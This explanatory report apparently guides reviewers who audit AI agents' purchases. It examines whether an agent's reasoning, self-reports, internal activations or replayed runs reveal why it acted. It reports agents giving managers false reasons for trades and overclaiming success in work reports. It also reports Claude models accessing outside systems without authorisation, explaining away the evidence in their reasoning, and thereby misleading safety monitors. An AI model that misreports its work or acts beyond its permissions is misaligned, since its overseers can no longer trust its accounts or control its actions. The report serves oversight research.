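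The content of the reasoning affected what the agents did. In a related test, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it wrote no reasoning, and in 6% when it used its own. When an equally long row of dots replaced the reasoning, the rate was 47%. Editing only the statements about locks in a finished piece of reasoning changed the action in only one pair, which suggests that the agents followed the plan reached in the reasoning more than the individual facts in it.

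When a file's state changed after the task started, swapping the reasoning had a clear effect on only one of the two models. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 when it used its own reasoning. Both models are small and come from the same developer. The researchers did not test whether a person reading the reasoning could have predicted the mistakes.

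Old reasoning can also mislead an agent. If a file had just become locked but an earlier note still described it as unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 of 75 cases when it did not reason again first. The count fell to 21 when it did reason again, and to 10 when the old notes were left out instead. A reviewer of the printer order should therefore start with the reasoning written immediately before the order, but also check whether an earlier plan, such as "budget $350 including ink", was still in the context.

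These experiments show that the text affected the next action, but not why a model wrote it. A sentence such as "this plan isn't a subscription" might lead directly to the purchase, but the model might have written it because of the shop's wording, the office note or a decision it had already made. Mouseli and Moayedi cite work in which researchers could sometimes detect a model's answer in its internal activity before the reasoning began.

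### Conclusions that do not follow

Wang distinguishes between a model drawing a conclusion from its reasoning and acting on that conclusion. He tested both steps in simulated poker games, where a program could compare each decision with the odds.

The agents' actions nearly always matched their stated conclusions. Wang asked them to state each decision on a separate labelled line, and the action contradicted that line in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a simple program extracted the conclusion from ordinary prose instead, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked the wrong option from sentences that mentioned several, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". DeepSeek-Reasoner returned its reasoning in a separate field, so its answers contained almost no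 text for the program to analyse.

A payment reviewer could make the same mistake with "I could buy the printer alone, but the bundle is better value". The reviewer should read the full passage before accusing an agent of acting against its own conclusion. A provider can avoid the problem by having the agent state its decision in a fixed format before each payment.

The first step, from reasoning to conclusion, was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the share of the pot it had to pay at 0.167. It correctly restated the rule to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05. The difference was 0.253, so it should have raised, but it only matched the bet and explained that its hand was of "marginal strength".

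Misapplied rules of this kind made up about a third of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could analyse. The others came from bad estimates or close calls. All but one of 218 misapplications were too cautious, so poor arithmetic was unlikely to be the cause, since it would have produced errors in both directions. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. The problem was much rarer in DeepSeek-Reasoner, where it accounted for 8% of errors.

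A reviewer can find such a mistake without outside records. If the agent wrote "limit $250, total $318, within budget", its conclusion contradicts its own figures. The stated rule cannot fully explain the purchase, so the reviewer has to look for whatever overrode it.

### Acting without the decisive evidence

Agents also act before they have the facts to justify it. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested this on 656 simulated tasks with ten combinations of model and scaffold. In a typical task, the agent had to refund a duplicate charge, but only after confirming that the charge was a duplicate and qualified for a refund. In tasks that called for a single action, the agent acted before establishing everything required in 37% to 67% of the runs in which it acted at all.

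The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these tasks and ran them with three combinations, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. The agents acted less often than before, but still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs in which they acted, they called the tool that should have supplied the missing record, though possibly only after acting.

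Agents acted in 22 of 129 runs when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, compared with 66 when the record was simply missing. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents responded more to the conflict between the claim and the records than to the absence of evidence alone.

The experiment gives reviewers less reason to infer that an agent acted because of a record just because it had that record. An agent that refunds a charge after reading proof that it was a duplicate may cite that proof as its reason, but in about half of the tasks the agents in the experiment acted without the decisive record. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a trace as evidence of what information was available, not of what the model relied on.

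### Accounts written for someone else

An agent writes a justification or final report for a reader, such as a manager, an approver or the user. In an early experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure who had inside information. In most runs it traded on the information, and it usually gave its manager a false reason. An auditor who relied on the report to the manager would have accepted the trade. In the Alpha Arena trading contest, each order came with a justification, but in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

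Faithful reasoning does not guarantee proper conduct either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Ren et al., 2026) examined nine models that set prices in simulated markets with two or three sellers, and found that the most collusive models were not the least faithful. The most faithful model still kept its prices above the competitive level. An agent could likewise give a faithful account of why it ignored a spending limit.

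Most evidence on agents' final reports comes from programming agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even when an agent completes its task successfully, its report may misdescribe what it saw or give a wrong technical explanation.

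A reviewer may have more reason to doubt an agent's claim of success than its admission of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents built other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both test cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. A shopping agent could make the same error if it checked a basket's total, added an ink plan and then reported that it had checked the total.

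### Anthropic's assessment of four incidents

The most detailed investigation of an agent's stated reasons concerns security tests, not payments. In 2026 Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable.

In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to have acted as they did because they mistook real systems for part of the simulation. The models often stated this belief in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported a preliminary finding of motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted new evidence in ways that preserved their original belief. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have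 made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

During a test run, Claude Mythos 5 clearly described about 1% of what it encountered as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. The model could recognise the evidence, but had explained it away in its reasoning during the run.

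Anthropic also reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, after adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it continued in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. "It thought this was a simulation" was therefore at best a partial explanation. Only an explicit statement that a system was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by its original route.

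By contrast, the content of an unreleased research model's reasoning largely determined its action, as in the filing experiments. The model had backed away from a target after recognising a real company's name, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It backed away every time when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

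Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. A reviewer can therefore reject an agent's explanation without showing that the agent lied. Biased reasoning can also mislead automated reviewers. Anthropic's new monitors for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems were simulated. A program that checked the printer agent's reasoning could likewise accept the claim that "this plan isn't a subscription".

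The assessment covers few incidents, and Anthropic was investigating its own models, using language models for some of the grading. The evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a shopping agent would reason this way.

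Training can also affect how much a model's reasoning reveals. In its August post, Anthropic disclosed that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models based on their written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. A reviewer cannot detect such training from the trace of one purchase and would have to ask the developer.

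### Questioning the agent afterwards

Anthropic questioned a model about an incident by cutting the record off at a chosen point, inserting a question and collecting the model's answers. A payment reviewer could cut the record just before the printer order and ask, for example, "What is the user's budget?" The answers would come from a copy of the model reading the same record, and several things besides what happened would affect them.

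In one case, the wording of the question had a large effect on the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access a system, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The second answer was correct, but it does not show that the model understood this when it acted. Likewise, if a reviewer asks the printer agent "Didn't you notice that the ink plan was a subscription?", the agent may say yes only because of how the question was worded.

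Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question included a promise that its operators would not read the reply, compared with 13% normally. When it acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases. Its answers also changed after the scaffold condensed the conversation. In one case, the share acknowledging possible harm rose from near zero to about 40%.

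A reviewer can limit these effects by asking open questions before mentioning the suspected mistake, putting them to several copies of the model at different points in the record, and keeping every answer. If nine of ten copies questioned at the point just before the order give $350 as the user's budget, the reviewer has a lead and can search the context for the source of that figure.

Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its newer methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. They are also easy to obtain, and reviewers can find in them a cause that nobody had considered. Their value in a payment review depends on how many of their claims the reviewer can check.

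### Checking an account claim by claim

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a system that links each claim in an agent's account to the actions, files and checks that support it. A reviewer can follow the same approach by hand:

1. Save the exact text and note whether it is reasoning, a justification, a summary or a later answer.
2. Split it into claims that could each be true or false separately.
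3. Check each claim about facts or actions against the trace and, where possible, against records that other companies hold.
4. Check whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given.
5. List anything relevant in the context that the account does not mention.
6. Mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unconfirmed.

Suppose the printer agent gives this account: "The user's budget was $350. I checked the shop's terms, and the ink plan can be cancelled at any time, so it isn't a subscription. I chose the bundle because it was the best value." The reviewer could divide it as follows:

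| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| The user's budget was $350 | The user's messages, as well as the signed mandate |
| The agent checked the shop's terms | Tool calls made before the order |
| The plan can be cancelled at any time | The terms the agent received, and the merchant's own copy |
| A plan that can be cancelled isn't a subscription | The user's wording and the ordinary meaning of the term |
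| The bundle was the best value | The prices and products in the agent's search results |
| The agent chose the bundle for its value | No record can confirm this |

The first claim shows why the reviewer needs to check more than one record. The mandate supports $350, but the user's first message set the limit at $250. If the office note was in the context, the reviewer should list it as something the agent omitted.

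The final claim stays unconfirmed even if the bundle was the best value, because the agent might have bought it for another reason. The review can report that the agent gave value as its reason, since the saved text proves this, but it should leave the cause open until someone tests it, for example by rerunning the agent with different prices.

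## What can be read from inside the model

Purchase records cannot confirm that the printer agent chose the bundle for its value. The model's internal computations are another source of evidence, and researchers can now decode some of them without relying on the model's own explanation. But few reviewers can access these computations, and finding information inside a model does not prove that the information caused the action.

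### Activations and who can recompute them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers based on the earlier tokens. The model uses the final numbers to predict the next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that has 2,880 activations per token at each layer. A 20,000-token trace would produce about 58 million numbers per layer.

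A provider does not have to store all these activations, because a reviewer can recompute them. The activations at a token depend only on that token, the tokens before it and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, recovered activations by running a saved prompt and output through the model in one pass. For the printer order, a reviewer would load the exact model version, supply everything up to the call that placed the order, and save the activations at chosen tokens. The model generates no new text in this pass, so random sampling cannot affect the result, but different hardware may cause small numerical differences.

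The context has to be exact, because leaving out the old office note or replacing the full reasoning with a summary changes the activations at every later token. OpenClaw's transcripts lack the assembled context, so they would give only approximate readings.

Customers of a hosted model usually cannot recompute activations, because the provider keeps the weights and returns only text. The security company Mitiga asked AI labs to give customers a feed of internal readings, but its *J-Space, Ten Weeks On* reports that there was still none ten weeks later. A company that runs its agent on an open-weight model can take the readings itself.

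Even a developer can lose the chance to examine a model's internals. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR's investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's 91-page report. A provider that wants evidence from activations for payment disputes therefore has to keep old model versions as well as logs.

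### A tool call decoded before the reasoning

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing in a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the list of activations at one token and layer, and w is the list of weights the probe learned from labelled examples. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88.

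Esakkiraja and colleagues used linear probes to test whether a model settles on a tool call before it starts reasoning. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two test sets, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests suited the available tools and others did not. They labelled each example by what the model went on to do, then trained probes on activations from different points in its reasoning.

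Just before the first word of reasoning, the best probes could already distinguish examples that ended in a tool call from those that did not. Given one of each, they scored the tool call higher more than 90% of the time for both models on both test sets. Performance dipped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probes' early predictions matched their final ones in over 80% of cases.

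A probe could do well on this test by reading the request instead of a decision, because a request with no suitable tool usually leads to no tool call. The researchers therefore also altered the activations, a technique called steering. They took the average activations before reasoning in examples that led to a tool call (μ₊), subtracted the average for the other examples (μ₋), and added the difference to the model's activations (h):

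h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

The number α sets the strength of the change. A positive value injects the tool-call signal, and a negative value suppresses it. At the greatest strength tested, with 100 examples for each figure, the models changed their decisions at these rates:

| Model and test set | Dropped the tool call after suppression | Made a tool call after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
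| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect was not caused by disturbing the models in general. However, the researchers kept applying the change while the models wrote their reasoning, so the test shows that the signal can influence the decision, but not that the models had decided before they began to reason.

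The written reasoning often changed to fit the altered decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally answered that it could not play music. After injection, it reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so. Two language models sorted the changes in reasoning into categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the cases in which injection made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of those, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

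Suppression more often led to hesitation. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model originally searched immediately. With the signal suppressed, it wrote almost three times as much reasoning, much of it about how to format the city's name, and then asked the user for more details.

These results give a payment reviewer reason to doubt that an agent's fluent justification came before its choice. The printer agent might have written "best value" to support a purchase it was already likely to make. But the researchers had pushed these models into their new decisions. The probe also predicted only whether a model would use a tool, while a reviewer of the printer order needs to know why the agent bought the ink plan.

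### Information that did not guide the action

An agent may have the information it needs and still choose badly. Okcu and colleagues studied this in a simple maze, where gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole maze as text before each move, and the researchers knew which moves were best. They trained probes to decode the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also used the model's moves to estimate how much it valued each position.

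They combined these estimates into a measure called the belief-action gap:

R = max V(a′) − V(a)

V(a) is the estimated value of the move the model made, averaged over the situations that were possible according to the probes. R is the gap between V(a) and the value of the best available move, calculated in the same way. If R is zero, the model chose the best move given its decoded beliefs and estimated preferences. Over 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

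Reasoning narrowed the gap even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. On situations not used in training, the probes were right about the key every time before reasoning and 89.5% of the time afterwards. The gap is only a rough measure. The estimated preferences predicted just 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning, so part of any gap could come from a poor estimate of those preferences.

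In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked it about the same maze in separate queries, it correctly said that the direction it had chosen was blocked. Like other answers given afterwards, these show that the model could recognise the wall, but not that it had done so when it moved.

The maze study also gave a different result for when a model settles on a choice. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. The model usually stated its choice much later. Where the researchers could identify such a statement, it came a median of 523 tokens after the preferred move stopped changing.

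The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks. The request alone often shows whether any tool suits it, while finding a route through a maze takes several steps. Choosing a printer within a budget is more like finding the route, so a reviewer should not assume the agent had decided before it compared the products.

### Translating activations into text

A probe can find only what someone trained it to detect. Newer methods produce text, so a reviewer can begin without knowing what to look for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says this training needs questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained. A reviewer could give such a model the activations from just before the printer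 order and ask what spending limit they represent.

Natural language autoencoders do not need labelled answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average error:

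L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstruction. A text that captures more information from the activation should allow a better reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the texts omitted a good deal.

One of their cases resembles a payment agent that misreports a total. Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In the graph, too, the model's earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

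The main weakness of these translations is invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such errors, and further training did not make them less common. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A reviewer could check "the user's limit is $350" against the context, but not "the model regards the plan as harmless".

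Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which auditors had to find a motive that developers had deliberately trained into a model. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the translations and in less than 3% without them. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, translating one layer of a 10,000-token trace would produce three million tokens, so a reviewer would have to pick a few points, such as the token just before the order.

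The Jacobian lens, a method that takes less compute, lists concepts a model represents in its middle layers instead of writing sentences about them. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version that more reliably found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They presented the work as preliminary.

Anthropic and OpenAI already use internal readings to monitor their models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work with results expected within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI uses activation probes as the first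 layer of a monitoring system that also includes reviews by AI models and people, according to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026).

Researchers are doing this work partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But the methods for reading a model's internals are not yet well understood. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work. A monitor can still be useful if it raises some false alarms, because someone can investigate each one. A payment review needs stronger evidence because its findings may decide who bears a loss.

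### From information present to information used

If the user's message is in the context, a probe may well find the $250 limit in the activations whether or not the limit affected the purchase. To find out whether the model used the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the action changes. The result needs a comparison with an irrelevant change of similar size, because any large disturbance might alter what the model does:

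net effect = change rate with the chosen direction − change rate with an irrelevant direction

For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, injecting the tool-call signal had a net effect of 62 percentage points (62 − 0). In the maze, Okcu and colleagues could predict how settled the choice was from the activations at the end of a piece of reasoning, but adding a direction associated with a particular move had no net effect. It produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at one layer for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

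Changing the words had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning stating that the model's second choice was correct, the preferred move switched to that choice in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how settled the original choice was. They do not conclude that the model did not use the information they had decoded, because it may have been stored in other layers or spread over more tokens than they changed.

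Researchers can also edit the translation of an activation and test whether the change affects the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the translation of an activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between them to the model's activations made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. This result is better evidence than the translation alone that the reward influenced the choice.

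Intervening on a model's internal state helps show whether the model used a piece of information or only had it, but does not settle the question. A large change may put the model in a state that would never occur in ordinary use, where the information could affect the action even if it played no part in the original decision. A small change that alters the action in the original context is more convincing. Replaying the run with different words in the context avoids the artificial state, but cannot show where in the model the information had its effect.

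### Possible use in a payment review

No published payment review appears to have used activations. Lindsey cites two investigations as examples of his team's forensic work, both of security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines nine test runs in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

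In the printer case, activations could help most in determining whether the model recognised the ink plan as a subscription, which the logs don't show. The provider could train a probe on other purchases, some with subscriptions and some without, and apply it to the activations from just before the order. The training examples should include subscriptions that aren't called "plans", or the probe might learn to detect only that word. A high score would be evidence that the model recognised the subscription and bought it anyway, rather than misunderstanding the plan. The provider could then strengthen the signal slightly and see whether the model dropped the plan from the order.

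Ren and colleagues rank model inspection just below records held by outside parties. That ranking depends on the measurement being sound and independent, but the provider of a hosted model would be examining its own product. A reviewer should therefore ask for the probe's error rate on purchases where the answer is known, and for the results of every intervention the provider tried, including any that had no effect.

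## Testing a suspected cause by replaying the run

A reviewer who suspects that the old office note led to the $350 ceiling can remove the note, run the agent again from the same point and see whether the ceiling changes. The test doesn't require access to the model's activations, so it also works with a hosted model. Agents often behave differently from one run to the next, so a single replay may end well for reasons unrelated to the missing note.

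### How to run a replay

The reviewer picks a point in the trace shortly before the suspected mistake and then works through these steps:

1. Restore the agent's context, memory and settings, and the state of its tools, such as the contents of the basket.
2. Replace the payment tool with a stub, a piece of code that accepts the call and returns a realistic reply without moving any money. Email and other tools with lasting effects need stubs as well.
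3. Change one input or one action.
4. Let the same agent continue on its own until it finishes.
5. Repeat this several times from the same point.
6. Run the same number of placebo replays, with nothing changed.
7. Compare how often the fault occurs with and without the change.

How exactly a reviewer can restore the state depends on what the provider logged.

Changing an input tests something different from changing an action. If the reviewer removes the office note, the agent still makes its own decision, so the replay tests whether the note affected that decision. If the reviewer instead replaces the order for the bundle with an order for the printer alone, the replay tests whether the task could still have ended well from that step, but it doesn't show why the agent chose the bundle.

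The reviewer also has to decide what the agent's other tools will return. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it gets frozen responses. In a live rerun, the agent might avoid the ink plan only because the shop has since changed its page. A controlled replay rules this out, but the saved responses may not cover a call the agent did not make in the original run. The reviewer needs a rule for such calls, such as stopping the replay and counting it as unresolved. The reviewer also has to reset any simulated basket or account before each attempt.

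Placebo replays, in which nothing is changed, show how often the agent would have avoided the fault anyway. They have to start at the same step and run through the same software as the replays with the change, because restarting an agent can itself affect what it does. If the change is a deletion, investigators can also try deleting an irrelevant note of similar length, to check whether the agent is reacting to the shorter context rather than to the missing information.

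### Causal repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to measure how well language models diagnose the failures of other agents. The diagnosing model reads a complete failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step and carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues from there. The score, which they call causal repair, is:

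causal repair = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here t is the chosen step, a′ is the replacement and aₜ is the agent's original action. Y is 1 if a continuation completes the task and 0 otherwise, and each sum runs over k continuations. Canale and Soulis used k = 5. If four of five continuations succeed after the replacement and one of five succeeds in the placebo replays, causal repair is 80% − 20%, or +60 percentage points.

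The failures came from a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents compensated customers for late deliveries, handled product recalls and recorded warehouse damage. A program compared the final state with the correct one, checking refunds to the cent. The simulation always returned the same result for the same call. Before each change, the software repeated the agent's recorded actions and confirmed that every response matched the original byte for byte. A reviewer of a real purchase could rarely restore the original conditions so exactly.

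Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and could succeed in at most one of five placebo replays started just before its first irreversible action. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each.

Of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order is not a reliable ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 when it ran at its highest.

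When the software picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without these placebo replays, a reviewer could conclude that a useless diagnosis had fixed more than a quarter of the failures it was tested on. The success rate also depends on where the replay starts. Placebo replays succeeded 19% of the time from steps in the first quarter of a run, but none could succeed from the final step, because repeating the last action reproduces the recorded ending.

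Effective repairs took two main forms. Some replacement actions made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a policy or an order, and these gained 41.1 points on average. Others redid the faulty operation directly and gained 46.5 points on average, though the two groups covered different failures. For five of the 62 failures, no model's repair worked in any continuation.

A language model can propose causes for a reviewer to test, but its proposals vary between attempts. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, it chose the same step both times in 74% of them. Its overall score barely changed, but its causal repair on individual failures differed by an average of 21 points. Asking several models, or one model several times, gives the reviewer a better list of suspected causes.

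GPT-6.1 Sol was also better at diagnosing failures than at preventing them. It scored +45.2 points on finished runs that it knew had failed, but +30.6 when it had to step in during the same runs without knowing how they would end. The other three models that did both tasks showed no significant difference between the two.

### A refund case with three diagnoses

In one of the failures, an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Near the end it issued a refund of €2.66 at step 42, emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checking program found one fault, a missing or incomplete email. The 13 diagnosing models proposed three kinds of repair:

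| Proposed change | Models | Successes after the change | Placebo successes | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| Step 34: look up an order again or for the first time | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 or +60 |

The diagnoses at steps 42 and 43 had opposite effects. The checker had found fault only with the email, so the €2.66 refund must have been correct. The proposed change overpaid the customer by €9.60, and the agent had no tool to reverse a refund, so it could no longer complete the task. With the original refund unchanged, the agent wrote an adequate email in three of five placebo replays.

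Comparison with the placebo replays showed that the change at step 42 did harm. Without them, the change would have looked merely useless, since the agent had also failed in the original run. A payment reviewer faces the same risk when a diagnosis identifies a suspicious amount in a trace as the fault but the real fault is in the next step.

However, five replays per group is a small sample. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap as large as five successes against one about 5% of the time, and a gap as large as three against none about 17% of the time. In the refund case, the irreversible overpayment explains why the change at step 42 failed every time. Without such an explanation, a reviewer needs more replays before relying on a gap of that size.

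### Scoring against human labels

Most tests of automated diagnosis compare the model's answer with the step that people marked as decisive. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known of these tests, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The decisive step is the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

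That definition describes a replay, but the annotators applied it by reading the logs. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the task. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and they sometimes disagreed until they had discussed a case. The best accuracy with the models of the time was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for the decisive step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

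Among later tests, Canale and Soulis list Who&When Pro and LongRCA, which have harder and longer traces, and CatchBench, which evaluates when someone could have caught a failure. Another later test, TraceElephant, provides complete traces and environments that can be rerun, both of which improved diagnosis.

A method can score well on a labelled test because of where the labels fall, even if it is poor at diagnosis. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one, without reading the run. The rule was correct 67% to 96% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step.

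The rule did well because most failures in Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service tests were omissions, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer over to a person while the task was still achievable. No single action had ruined these runs, so the labels marked the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. Naagarajan and Streif searched every failed run for an action after which the correct result was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%. The share was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks.

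They propose subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that ignores a run's contents:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each position rule selects the same step in every run, either the first, the middle or the last. On failures where the agent gave up, none of the tested methods did better than the best position rule, although several published systems clearly did on other sets of failures. A payment reviewer considering a diagnostic tool should therefore ask how much it improves on these rules. An irreversible wrong payment makes the intended result impossible, so it is more likely than an omission to have a decisive step that replay can confirm.

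The last-step rule did poorly when Canale and Soulis scored it by replay. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the final step reduced its causal repair from +45.2 to +28.1. They also compared each model's choice of step with the other models' most common choice, which served as a stand-in for a label. GPT-6 Astra matched that choice most often, on 87% of failures, but ranked only eighth in causal repair, so a model can agree with others about where a run went wrong and still propose a poor correction.

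### How closely a replay repeats the original

Two replays can end with the same payment after taking different routes. Khatchadourian compared 2,957 recorded runs on two invented financial tasks. In one, agents assessed transaction alerts for compliance problems. In the other, they dealt with errors in financial data. A case counted as repeated only if all its runs agreed, and the results depended on what he compared:

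| Model and task | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 84% | 56% | 26% |

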